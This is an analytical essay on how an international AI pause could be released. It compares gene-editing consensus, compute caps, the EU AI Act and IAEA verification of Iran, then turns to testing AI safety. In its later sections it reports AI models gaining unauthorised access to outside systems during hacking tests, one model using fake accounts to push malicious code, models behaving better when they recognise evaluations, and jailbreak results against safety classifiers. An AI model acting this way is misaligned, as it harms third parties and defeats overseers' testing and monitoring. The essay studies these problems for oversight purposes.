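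The larger disagreement is about whether the numbers still match what the signatories wanted. Some signatories may have pictured a settled body of knowledge, like the evidence that smoking causes cancer, but 80% of the people surveyed can agree on a guess. Writing the clause doesn't prevent that argument, but it lets the parties have it during the negotiations, before anyone knows which side the survey results will favour.

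### "Broad societal consensus" on human gene editing

The closest precedent for the statement's test concerns heritable genome editing, in which doctors would change the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and so of any resulting child and that child's descendants. The American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit on it in Washington in December 2015. *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), issued by the summit's organising committee, said that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee wanted the matter revisited regularly, but it didn't say who would judge whether the consensus existed.

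Fourteen months later, the two U.S. academies that had co-hosted the summit concluded in a report that clinical trials "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Françoise Baylis, a Canadian bioethicist who had helped write the 2015 statement, complained in *Human germline genome editing* (2017) that the academies had "jettisoned" the requirement for societal consensus "with nary a word". She also acknowledged that nobody had agreed on what societal consensus meant, or on how safe was safe enough, though she saw this as an opportunity for discussion.

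In *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017), Baylis asked how anyone would recognise a broad societal consensus and admitted she had no complete answer. She suggested starting with communities that already decide by consensus. Among the Navajo, according to a philosopher she cites, discussion continues until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think it worth pressing their view. Quakers look for a sense that the group as a whole is moving in one direction, even if some members don't fully agree. These methods work among people who know each other and expect to go on living together, but it's not obvious how they would work for several billion strangers.

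At the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twins had already been born from embryos he had edited. The organising committee condemned the experiment, but it did not mention societal consensus in its conclusions, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). It listed criteria including independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative and a plan for long-term follow-up, and called for a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. It expected public acceptability to vary between jurisdictions.

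Many of He's critics nevertheless accused him of violating an international consensus. In *Human Genome Editing*, for Issues in Science and Technology (2019), Baylis found that they meant at least three different things: the laws and treaties that prohibit heritable editing, agreement among scientists, and the societal consensus demanded in 2015. The bioethicist Alta Charo, who had co-chaired the committee behind the 2017 report, thought a global consensus was "simply impossible" and asked whether it would mean a majority, a poll or a vote. Baylis replied that consensus meant neither unanimity nor majority rule, and that the process of seeking it might matter most. That is a reasonable view of public debate, but an assessor couldn't use it to decide when the process was complete.

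The academies kept changing the test. Baylis reports that a few weeks after the Hong Kong summit, the presidents of three academies published an editorial calling for broad scientific consensus instead. By March 2019, in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework*, academy leaders again recognised the need for "broad societal consensus before making any decisions". They were responding to the geneticist Eric Lander and others, who had proposed a moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a specific use if its authorities found a broad societal consensus in favour. Macintosh notes that the plan ruled out a simple majority but did not specify what larger share would be enough. If the required share were three-quarters, the two-thirds support that some polls have found for treating serious disease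 would fall short.

In 2020 an international commission convened by the U.S. academies and the Royal Society described a route to clinical use only for couples who carry a mutation that causes a serious single-gene disease and who have few or no unaffected embryos. Doctors could change the mutation only to a common, harmless version of the gene. This is much more specific than anything in the 2015 statement. But Scully (2020), in *Heritable human genome editing*, observed that the commission focused on scientific and technical questions and kept away from social and ethical ones. It therefore made only the technical half of the original test more precise, which was the easier half. According to Macintosh, critics promptly repeated that nobody should proceed without consensus. Macintosh thinks consensus is the wrong test and that ordinary regulation for safety and efficacy should replace it.

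The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) sets minimum conditions of reasonable safety and efficacy, legal approval and rigorous oversight, and adds that societal discussion and policy debate have not "been concluded". A debate can conclude without agreement, for example when a parliament votes, so this leaves a weaker social requirement than the 2015 wording did. Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues (2024), in *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing*, see a broader shift since 2015, from asking whether anyone should edit the human germline at all to setting the conditions for doing so.

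The 2023 committee still called heritable editing unacceptable, so the vague wording had not led the academies to approve it too early. Vague words can settle extreme cases, such as He's experiment, which failed every version of the test. But they also let the academies drop the consensus requirement, restore it and soften it without ever having to say whether it had been met. These changes had no direct legal effect because the 2015 statement was only advice. Rival governments that had given up something valuable in return for such a condition would have much more reason to fight over changes to it.

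### When a precise number goes out of date

The opposite mistake is to choose a number that becomes wrong. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission. These thresholds are specific, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. Like any compute cap, the thresholds also stay fixed while better algorithms and data make the systems just below them more capable.

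Suppose these improvements double the value of each operation every year. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would have required about 3 × 10²⁵ at the start. After seven years, a run of just under 10²² would produce a model that would have required slightly more operations at the start than the original ban allowed. A company could then legally train, without permission or monitoring, the kind of system the treaty was written to prevent.

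Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms to slow this process. If those restrictions held the improvement to 10% a year, making up the hundredfold difference between the thresholds would take about 48 years instead of seven. Their proposal would also let the parties change the thresholds after the treaty takes effect, which solves the problem of an outdated number but makes the condition easier to rewrite.

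A release condition is especially exposed to this problem because negotiators write it years before anyone uses it. Suppose a treaty promises to raise the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations once researchers pass certain tests. The parties might regard a tenfold increase as a modest first step. But if training efficiency doubles every year and researchers take seven years to pass the tests, the new cap will allow models that would have needed more than 10²⁷ operations when the parties signed, over a thousand times the original limit.

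Drafters could instead adjust the number for progress and set the cap at "the equivalent of 10²⁴ operations with 2026 methods". Somebody would then have to estimate how much methods had improved, and experts could reasonably disagree. Drafters could also refer to capability directly, as the 2023 open letter did when it asked laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Better algorithms don't move that line, because it covers any model that exceeds GPT-4, however little compute it used. But the letter didn't say which tests would show that one model was more powerful than another, and a line drawn at the frontier in 2023 would now cover many ordinary models. Both alternatives keep better algorithms from making the cap outdated, but they restore some of the judgement that the number was supposed to remove.

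### The EU's choice of a date over a condition

European legislators recently had to choose between a date and a condition for when part of the EU's AI Act would start to apply. The Act imposes special duties on companies whose systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards for complying were not ready, so companies could not be sure how to show that they met the law.

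In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the start of the duties depend on the missing standards. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes how the Commission would confirm that suitable support was available. The duties would begin six months later for high-risk uses such as hiring, and twelve months later for AI in regulated products. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would still start on fixed final dates.

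Everybody would know whether the Commission had issued a decision, so this condition looks specific, but the facts behind the decision were less clear. Harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines could all count as support, so the Commission could have helped to meet the condition by writing the guidelines itself. Companies would have had to guess when the standards would be finished and what the Commission would accept in their place.

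EU legislators replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* reports that the European Parliament's committees backed the change in March 2026, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, because a conditional start would create uncertainty. The Council, which represents the member states, also wanted fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final law was in force by late July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the listed high-risk uses, with other deadlines moving to 2028.

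A date is as specific as a condition can be, and companies can plan around it. But it doesn't make the standards arrive any sooner, and the legislators set it by moving an earlier date that was just as precise. Choosing the wrong date might also do more harm in an AI pause. Companies will have duties that they can't easily show they have met if the standards are late again. But if a pause ended on a fixed date before the safety research was ready, developers would be free to build the systems that the research was supposed to make safe.

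## Verifiability: what outside parties can check

Two parties can both know a fact and still be unable to make a contract depend on it, because a court couldn't tell which of them was lying. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable. The distinction is central to the theory of incomplete contracts, which Oliver Hart developed with Sanford Grossman and later John Moore. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017) describes a power plant that buys its coal from the mine next door. The plant's managers may know what the coal costs to dig, but if they can't prove it to a judge, a clause that ties the price to the cost will only lead to disputes.

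The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 how a contract could get round this. Suppose the mine announces a cost of $80 a tonne and the plant replies that the true cost is $60. The mine must pay a large fine to a third party, and may then sell at $70. It would lose money at that price if its cost were really $80, so if it sells, it was lying, and the plant collects the fine. If it refuses, the plant pays a fine for the false accusation. The mine foresees this, so it tells the truth at the start. Hart accepts the logic but knows of no real contract that works this way.

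The method would help even less with an AI pause. It can make a company reveal what it knows, but the company may be sincerely mistaken about its system's safety. Rival governments are also in a worse position than the power plant, because they often can't see into each other's laboratories at all. So a release condition may depend on facts that only one side knows, or that nobody knows.

Hart argues that when a contract can't specify what should happen, it matters who has the right to decide. Venture capital contracts often tie that right to something verifiable. For example, investors may gain control of a start-up's board if its earnings fall below a stated level. Likewise, a treaty could require a unanimous vote to raise a compute cap, but only a two-thirds vote once inspectors have accounted for 95% of advanced chips. Reaching that threshold would reduce the number of governments that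 had to be persuaded, though it wouldn't show that AI was safe.

A verifiable condition needs unambiguous wording, evidence that somebody can obtain, and rivals who trust that evidence. Finke points out that clear wording does not guarantee trust. For example, the condition "no country keeps more than 10,000 advanced chips outside monitored sites" is fairly clear, and American intelligence might have good evidence about a hidden site in China. But the United States might refuse to reveal how it got the evidence, and China could then call it a fabrication.

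### From a date to a safe system

The table runs from the criteria that are easiest to verify to the hardest.

| Criterion | Who could check it | How a party could dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| A date has arrived | Anyone | By arguing about when the clock started |
| A law is in force | Anyone who can read the official record | By denying that the law has the required content, or that anyone enforces it |
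| Chips or compute are below a stated number | Inspectors with access to data centres and sales records | By alleging hidden chips, or contesting how to compare different models of chip |
| Researchers have published a stated result | Specialists, if they have the data and often the same AI model | By failing to reproduce it, or denying that it applies to larger systems |
| Experts judge the risk acceptable | Anyone can count the votes, but only other experts can assess the reasons | By objecting to the choice of experts or the question |
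| A system is safe | Nobody directly, though testers can look for failures | By arguing that the tests missed something, or that the system behaved differently because it was under test |

The order is approximate. Anyone with the right software can check a formal mathematical proof, so it is easier to verify than a count of chips spread across a continent. But a proof about an AI system depends on assumptions about the system and its surroundings, and people can dispute those as they would any other expert judgement.

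Finke gives the absence of AI incidents a high grade for verifiability, which seems generous. Finke acknowledges that it can be unclear whether to attribute harm to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. One database Finke cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. If a pause could end only after two years without a serious incident, governments would argue over whether each incident counted.

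Drafters can make a hard criterion look easy to check by having an institution judge it. "The Safety Board has certified the system" is as easy to check as whether a law is in force, because the Board either has or hasn't issued a certificate. But the Board still needs evidence, and the other parties must decide whether to believe the Board.

### Checking that a pause holds, and checking that it can end

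Most research on verifying AI agreements is about checking whether countries are obeying a limit. Finke notes that the methods for this might not overlap much with the methods for deciding when to relax one. An inspector checking compliance looks for an existing activity, such as a forbidden training run, which usually needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Someone deciding whether to relax the limit wants to know how a system that nobody has built yet would behave.

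To check compliance, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. The parties would then track new chips from the few factories that make them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) or their equivalent in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

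If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the treaty bans training, but only two weeks to reach 10²², the level above which a run requires approval. The limit on cluster size therefore does much more to prevent banned runs than unapproved ones, assuming nobody links many small clusters together.

Inspectors also have to know where the chips are kept and what they are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways to check this between governments that expect each other to cheat. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, chips might report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within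 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, so a government that extracted the key could answer from the declared site while using the chip somewhere else.

A data centre's operator could show what its chips are doing by keeping a log of their work and letting inspectors re-run a sample. The operator would then argue that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. At the same assumed chip speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 556,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the operator would have to account for more than 92% of them. But a forbidden run could be spread over a year, and to rule that out the operator would have to account for more than 99.3% of the year's chip-hours.

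Another method restricts how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart's example is a group of 128 chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. Such a group can still answer users' questions, since text takes up little space, but it can't efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Secure processors attached to the chips could also save snapshots of the chips' memory, for comparison with the work the operator declared. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, although more physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

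Chip tracking would help with some release decisions. Before raising a cap, governments will want to know that they could detect a breach of the new one, and a few years of successful tracking would be good evidence of that. A treaty could reasonably make such a record part of its release condition. But the record would be evidence only that the parties can control AI development. They would still need evidence that the next systems are safe.

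Whistleblowers and interviews with staff can serve both purposes, because an employee can report a suppressed safety test as well as a hidden data centre. The method closest to a release check is a way to prove that test results are authentic. The assessor needs to know that the model under test is the one the company will deploy, and that nobody has interfered with the test. Scher and Thiergart warn that even then, many important properties may remain unverifiable, because the science of testing AI models is still young.

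### A compliance finding as a release condition

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers made the end of restrictions depend on a finding of compliance. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions in stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, assessed compliance.

The first stage of sanctions relief under the Iran nuclear deal depended on a list of physical steps, such as changes to Iran's enrichment plants and uranium stocks. According to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*, the deal came into effect on 18 October 2015, and most EU and UN sanctions ended 90 days later, on 16 January 2016, once the IAEA had verified the steps.

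The second stage was much harder to verify. The deal's implementation plan, *Annex V*, schedules it for eight years after the deal took effect, or sooner if the IAEA reports a "Broader Conclusion", its formal finding that Iran is using all its nuclear material peacefully. The EU would then end its remaining proliferation-related sanctions, and the U.S. government would ask Congress to repeal the sanctions set by U.S. law. Everyone would know whether the IAEA had sent its report, but the agency first had to satisfy itself that there was no nuclear material in use for other purposes anywhere in the country.

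For decades, the IAEA had mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared to it. Iraq then turned out to have run a secret weapons programme while a full inspection agreement was in force, which, as the IAEA later explained, showed that inspectors must also look for what governments don't declare. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more places. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains that the agency draws the Broader Conclusion only for countries with both agreements in force, and only if it finds no sign that:

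- the country has diverted declared material from peaceful use;
- declared sites have produced or processed material that the country did not declare;
- undeclared nuclear material or activities exist anywhere in the country.

The agency compares the government's own reports with inspection results, published information and information from third parties, and it must deal appropriately with every discrepancy it finds. A favourable conclusion means that people with wide access searched thoroughly and found no sign of a secret programme, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

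The process is slow. Japan brought its Additional Protocol into force in December 1999, and its mission in Vienna told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that Japan had received the finding every year since 2004. Morocco's protocol has been in force since 2011, but Morocco first received the finding in the IAEA's review of 2024. At the end of 2022, 74 countries had the finding and another 60 had both agreements in force but were still under evaluation. By the review of 2025, according to the EU, the figures were 75 and 63. The countries still under evaluation in 2023 included Haiti and Vanuatu, which few people suspect of building a bomb, so a long wait doesn't necessarily indicate suspicion.

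Estimates of how long the finding would take for Iran varied widely. Shortly before the deal, the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, said "years and years", as Israel National News reported. Hibbs (2015), in *The Aim of IAEA Verification in Iran*, thought a country with limited but sensitive nuclear work might need about six years if it cooperated fully, and perhaps less in Iran's case because the agency had already investigated it for twelve. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, thought under four years was technically possible. In *Legitimizing Iran's Nuclear Program with a Broader Conclusion* (2016), written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank critical of the deal, he added that inspectors would need access to military sites and to people who might have worked on weapons.

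Hibbs explains why the negotiators paired the finding with a date. Some officials wanted to require the finding before lifting the last sanctions. Others thought Iran's past was so murky that the IAEA might never be able to make the finding. Iran feared that its adversaries, particularly Israel, would keep making allegations that the agency would have to investigate, postponing the finding indefinitely. The date protected Iran against this, but it also allowed the sanctions to end without anyone establishing that the programme was peaceful.

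The early route had another weakness. The IAEA gives the finding only where the Additional Protocol is in force, but the deal let Iran apply the protocol provisionally and required it to seek ratification only at the second stage. Iran could therefore reach that stage early only by ratifying the protocol before it had to. Hibbs says the negotiators left ratification until later so that Iran could use it as leverage over American lawmakers who might refuse to lift sanctions. Anyone who uses an existing finding as a release condition should check what the assessor requires before giving it.

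Heinonen pointed out that the Broader Conclusion covers whether a country has undeclared nuclear activities, but not what the country intends in the long term. Iran could have received the finding promptly and still, as the deal's limits expired, become able to produce weapons-grade uranium quickly. An AI treaty would have a similar problem if it ended "when inspectors find no undeclared training runs". The finding would show that governments had kept their promises, but not what they would do once they were free to train larger systems.

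### How the deal ended

The United States withdrew in May 2018, about 28 months after Iran began applying the Additional Protocol and well before even Heinonen expected a finding to be possible. Iran began breaching the deal's limits in July 2019, according to The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, according to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). That closed the early route. Because the deal broke down first, its history doesn't show whether Iran could have earned the finding.

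A set of UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme expired on 18 October 2023, even though Iran was breaching the deal. The EU's sanctions were due to end the same day, but ending them required the EU to act. It kept them in place, citing Iran's non-compliance.

The deal also allowed the other parties to reverse an earlier release, through a procedure called snapback. If a participant complained to the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by themselves. The complaint did not require a finding from the IAEA, so one government's accusation could start a reversal, even though early release depended on years of neutral investigation. That imbalance makes sense if wrongly lifting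 restrictions is much worse than wrongly keeping them, but it gives the restricted party less reason to trust that its relief will last.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the procedure for reimposing UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. The UN sanctions returned a month later, and the EU restored its own the following day. All provisions of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) would otherwise have ended on 18 October, ten years after the nuclear deal took effect. Iran, Russia and China rejected the reimposition as invalid, so the parties still disagreed about which sanctions were in force, even though the procedure had a fixed timetable.

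Verification has since largely collapsed. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. After a second conflict began in February 2026, the agency stopped verification under Iran's inspection agreement, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group that analyses nuclear programmes.

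Inspectors may find it hard to fill such a gap later. In 2016, Heinonen was still worried about uranium mining, centrifuge research and equipment manufacturing that the IAEA could not monitor closely between 2005 and 2013. A similar gap could be worse for AI, because a forbidden training run produces a file that somebody can copy and hide, whereas inspectors can look for uranium and weigh it.

### Evidence that gives away secrets

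A company that wants to prove its system safe may have to reveal information it would rather keep secret. The most sensitive is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the system. Governments will also worry about this if a rival's inspectors want access. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own treaty.

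One technical answer is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved. The company loads its model's weights, the assessor loads the tests, and only the agreed results come out. Neither side sees what the other loaded, so the company can't train its next model to pass the tests. The processor could also produce a digital fingerprint of the weights, which the assessor could compare with the deployed model's. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. China might also hesitate to trust a processor designed in the United States.

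The two sides could instead run the tests in a data centre that both consider secure. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", because each side must believe that the other has hidden nothing in the building or its equipment. The two sides could also have an AI system they both trust examine the model and report only its conclusion. That could allow much more complex checks, but they would first have to agree that the system was reliable.

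Sealed tests also limit what an assessor can learn. If a model gives one strange answer among 10,000, the assessor will want to ask follow-up questions, inspect the training data and perhaps retrain the model to see whether the behaviour returns. A system that reports only "pass" or "fail" prevents this. The IAEA's finding is credible largely because inspectors can pursue discrepancies that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. Giving inspectors the same freedom in an AI laboratory would reveal far more about the laboratory than a test score does.

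Safety methods are harder to keep secret than weights if the pause is to end for everyone. A company might prove that its system is safe without revealing how it made the system safe. That could justify letting that company proceed, but raising the cap for all developers would also let competitors proceed without knowing the method. Lifting the pause for everyone therefore requires developers to publish their safety methods, or at least share them with each other. But a detailed account of a method might also help people train more capable systems, and the treaty might restrict some of that research.

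Governments could let a small group of inspectors see everything but publish only their conclusions. The IAEA works roughly this way, and keeps most of what its inspectors learn confidential. This arrangement gives the inspected country a reason to influence who inspects it. In 2023 Iran withdrew its permission for several experienced IAEA inspectors, which the IAEA said had "directly and seriously affected" its work, particularly at the enrichment plants.

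## Verifying that an AI system is safe

Most people who favour a pause want it to end when AI is safe. Other criteria, such as a working regulator or a register of chips, matter to them mainly because they make safety more likely. But calling a system safe means claiming that it will never behave dangerously, and a tester who finds no dangerous behaviour may not have tested the situations in which it would occur.

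An AI model's good behaviour in one situation is uncertain evidence of how it will behave in the next. Engineers know how steel bends, so they can test a bridge with heavy lorries and predict how it will carry lighter ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, which developers train on data instead of designing part by part. Safety also depends on a model's surroundings, so the same model might be safe behind filters and monitoring but dangerous once somebody has stolen its weights. A pause also forbids building the systems that matter most, so an assessor must either test weaker ones and extrapolate, or let one developer build a new system under strict controls.

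### How many clean tests would be enough

Suppose an assessor puts a model through *n* trials and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 0.05 when *p* ≈ 3/*n*

An assessor who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. Showing at this confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If one trial fails, that last number rises to about 4.7 million.

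Even a model that fails only once in a million requests would fail 1,000 times a day if it answered a billion requests a day. That might be tolerable if a failure is a rude reply, but a catastrophe must be unlikely to happen even once. Suppose a model will have *N* real opportunities to cause a catastrophe, and a treaty requires 95% confidence that the total risk is below 1%. The failure rate per opportunity must then be below 0.01/*N*. Showing this takes about 300 × *N* trials without a failure, which is 300 times as many opportunities as the model would ever have in use. Tests of behaviour therefore can't show by themselves that a model meets such a condition.

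The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that testers notice every failure. Three million prompts generated from 1,000 templates may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials. If testers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

An outside assessor's request for evidence helped Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, find a safety incident it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the batch in August while assembling material for METR, a research group that assesses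 risks from advanced AI. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

### When a model recognises the test

Safety tests stop being representative of real use if a model can tell the two apart. Findings from 2025 and 2026 suggest that leading models sometimes can, and that some behave better when they recognize a test. A model could do this without intending to deceive anyone if it learned in training that caution is rewarded in situations that resemble tests.

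Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. Only 30,000 of three million clean trials then provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound weakens from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. The assessor doesn't know which case applies, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its own argument that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

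The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

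Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. The better results are evidence for lifting a pause if they came from training, but if they came from awareness, the test has stopped working. A release condition based only on scores could not distinguish between these cases. Even 43 runs without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 7%.

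A model's belief that it is in a test can also make it look less safe than it is. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, its testing partner had incorrectly told Claude, through the test setup, that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that takes real computers for simulated ones may do things it would avoid elsewhere, so those tests could have made Claude look worse than it would be in ordinary use.

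Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or replay real conversations, but the most representative evidence comes from watching a model in use, which requires releasing it first. A cautious drafter could therefore use behavioural tests mainly to block release, because one serious failure is a good reason to keep a pause, while passing every test shows only that failures are rare in the situations testers anticipated.

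### Paying outsiders to break it

Random trials measure how often a model fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. A terrorist would search for an approach that works, so an assessor needs people to search for one too, which AI companies call red-teaming. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The most dangerous kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every question in a subject such as chemical weapons.

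Finke takes *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) as a model for a release condition. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, tested a prototype in which separate AI models, called classifiers, screened what went into Claude and what came out. They invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic (2025) reports that 183 of them took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours over two months. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though testers did extract some harmful information.

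A treaty that copied this test would need to change it in two ways. First, it would have to require the system to be useful, as Finke's version does by asking for performance above a set level. Otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass, and the prototype already refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Second, it would have to count failures in any component, because the harm is the same whichever one fails. One tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. They reasonably didn't count this against the classifiers, but a treaty would have to count it against the system.

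In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get past a version of the system on eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, and the company did not fix weaknesses during the week, which it could do in normal operation.

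*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests of the previous generation and of three new designs. The table gives the results of all six rounds.

| System | Amount of testing | Attacks that worked on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited testers | Over 3,000 hours | None |
| Public challenge | About 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |
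| Previous generation, retested | 695,000 queries | Four, after 27 hours each on average |
| First new design | 226,000 queries | One, after 100 hours |
| Second new design | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty programme, but other experts found some |
| Final design | Over 1,700 hours | None |

The clearest warning comes from the second new design, in which paid testers found no universal jailbreak. It would have met a condition that required only that result. Experts outside the programme then broke it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The rule of three can't bound this risk, because attackers don't sample at random. A clean result shows only that particular testers failed in the time they had, and better attackers may succeed.

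Differences between designs can also be due to chance. The testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in the previous generation and two in the first new design, about half the rate per query. If the two designs were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time.

A condition that counts hours of human effort will soon be out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with that year's bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Automated attackers make thorough testing much cheaper. They will also become available to people who want biological weapons, so a treaty should require a system to withstand the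 best attack methods known at the time of release.

Finke adds that a model gets more than 3,000 hours of exposure once it is in use, since 3,000 people could reach that total by using it for an hour each. This kind of test also addresses misuse, but a system that reliably refuses to help with nerve agents could still act against its operators for reasons of its own.

### Looking inside the model

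An assessor who could read a model's internal workings would need to infer less from its behaviour. If a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test, that recognition might be visible in those workings. Researchers could then try to suppress it and see whether the good behaviour continued.

The field that attempts this is called interpretability. Its most ambitious programme, which Finke traces to the researchers Chris Olah and Nelson Elhage, tries to break a model's computation into "features", each matching a concept people can understand. Finke suggests that a release condition could require an exhaustive set of such features that explains a capable model's outputs. The set would need to be exhaustive because one covering 95% of the model's computation might omit the part that matters, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a set is complete.

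Two of the leading laboratories have moved away from that programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediately useful problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months. A complete account of those mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text is going better, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

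The need for such tools is also growing. Many safety checks rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this continues, outside assessors will learn less from a model's text, and a condition based on text alone will become less accurate even if its wording stays the same.

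For now, evidence from a model's internals can justify keeping a pause more easily than ending one. A clear sign that a model is concealing something is a reason to keep the pause, but finding no such sign is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because nobody knows how often the tools miss deception. To measure that, researchers need models they know are deceptive. They can train models to deceive, but deception that arises without such training may look different inside the model.

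Developers could also ruin the evidence by accident. If a company retrains its model until the assessor's tools stop flagging bad reasoning, it may have removed that reasoning or only taught the model to reason in a way the tools don't detect. A release condition that uses internal evidence should therefore forbid developers from training against the assessor's tools.

### Mathematical guarantees

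Unlike tests, which can only sample what a system does, a proof can cover every case. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed using interpretability to extract the algorithm a neural network has learned, stating the safety requirements mathematically, and proving that the algorithm meets them. The program would come with its proof, which a computer would check before running the program. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so even an untrusted AI system could write it.

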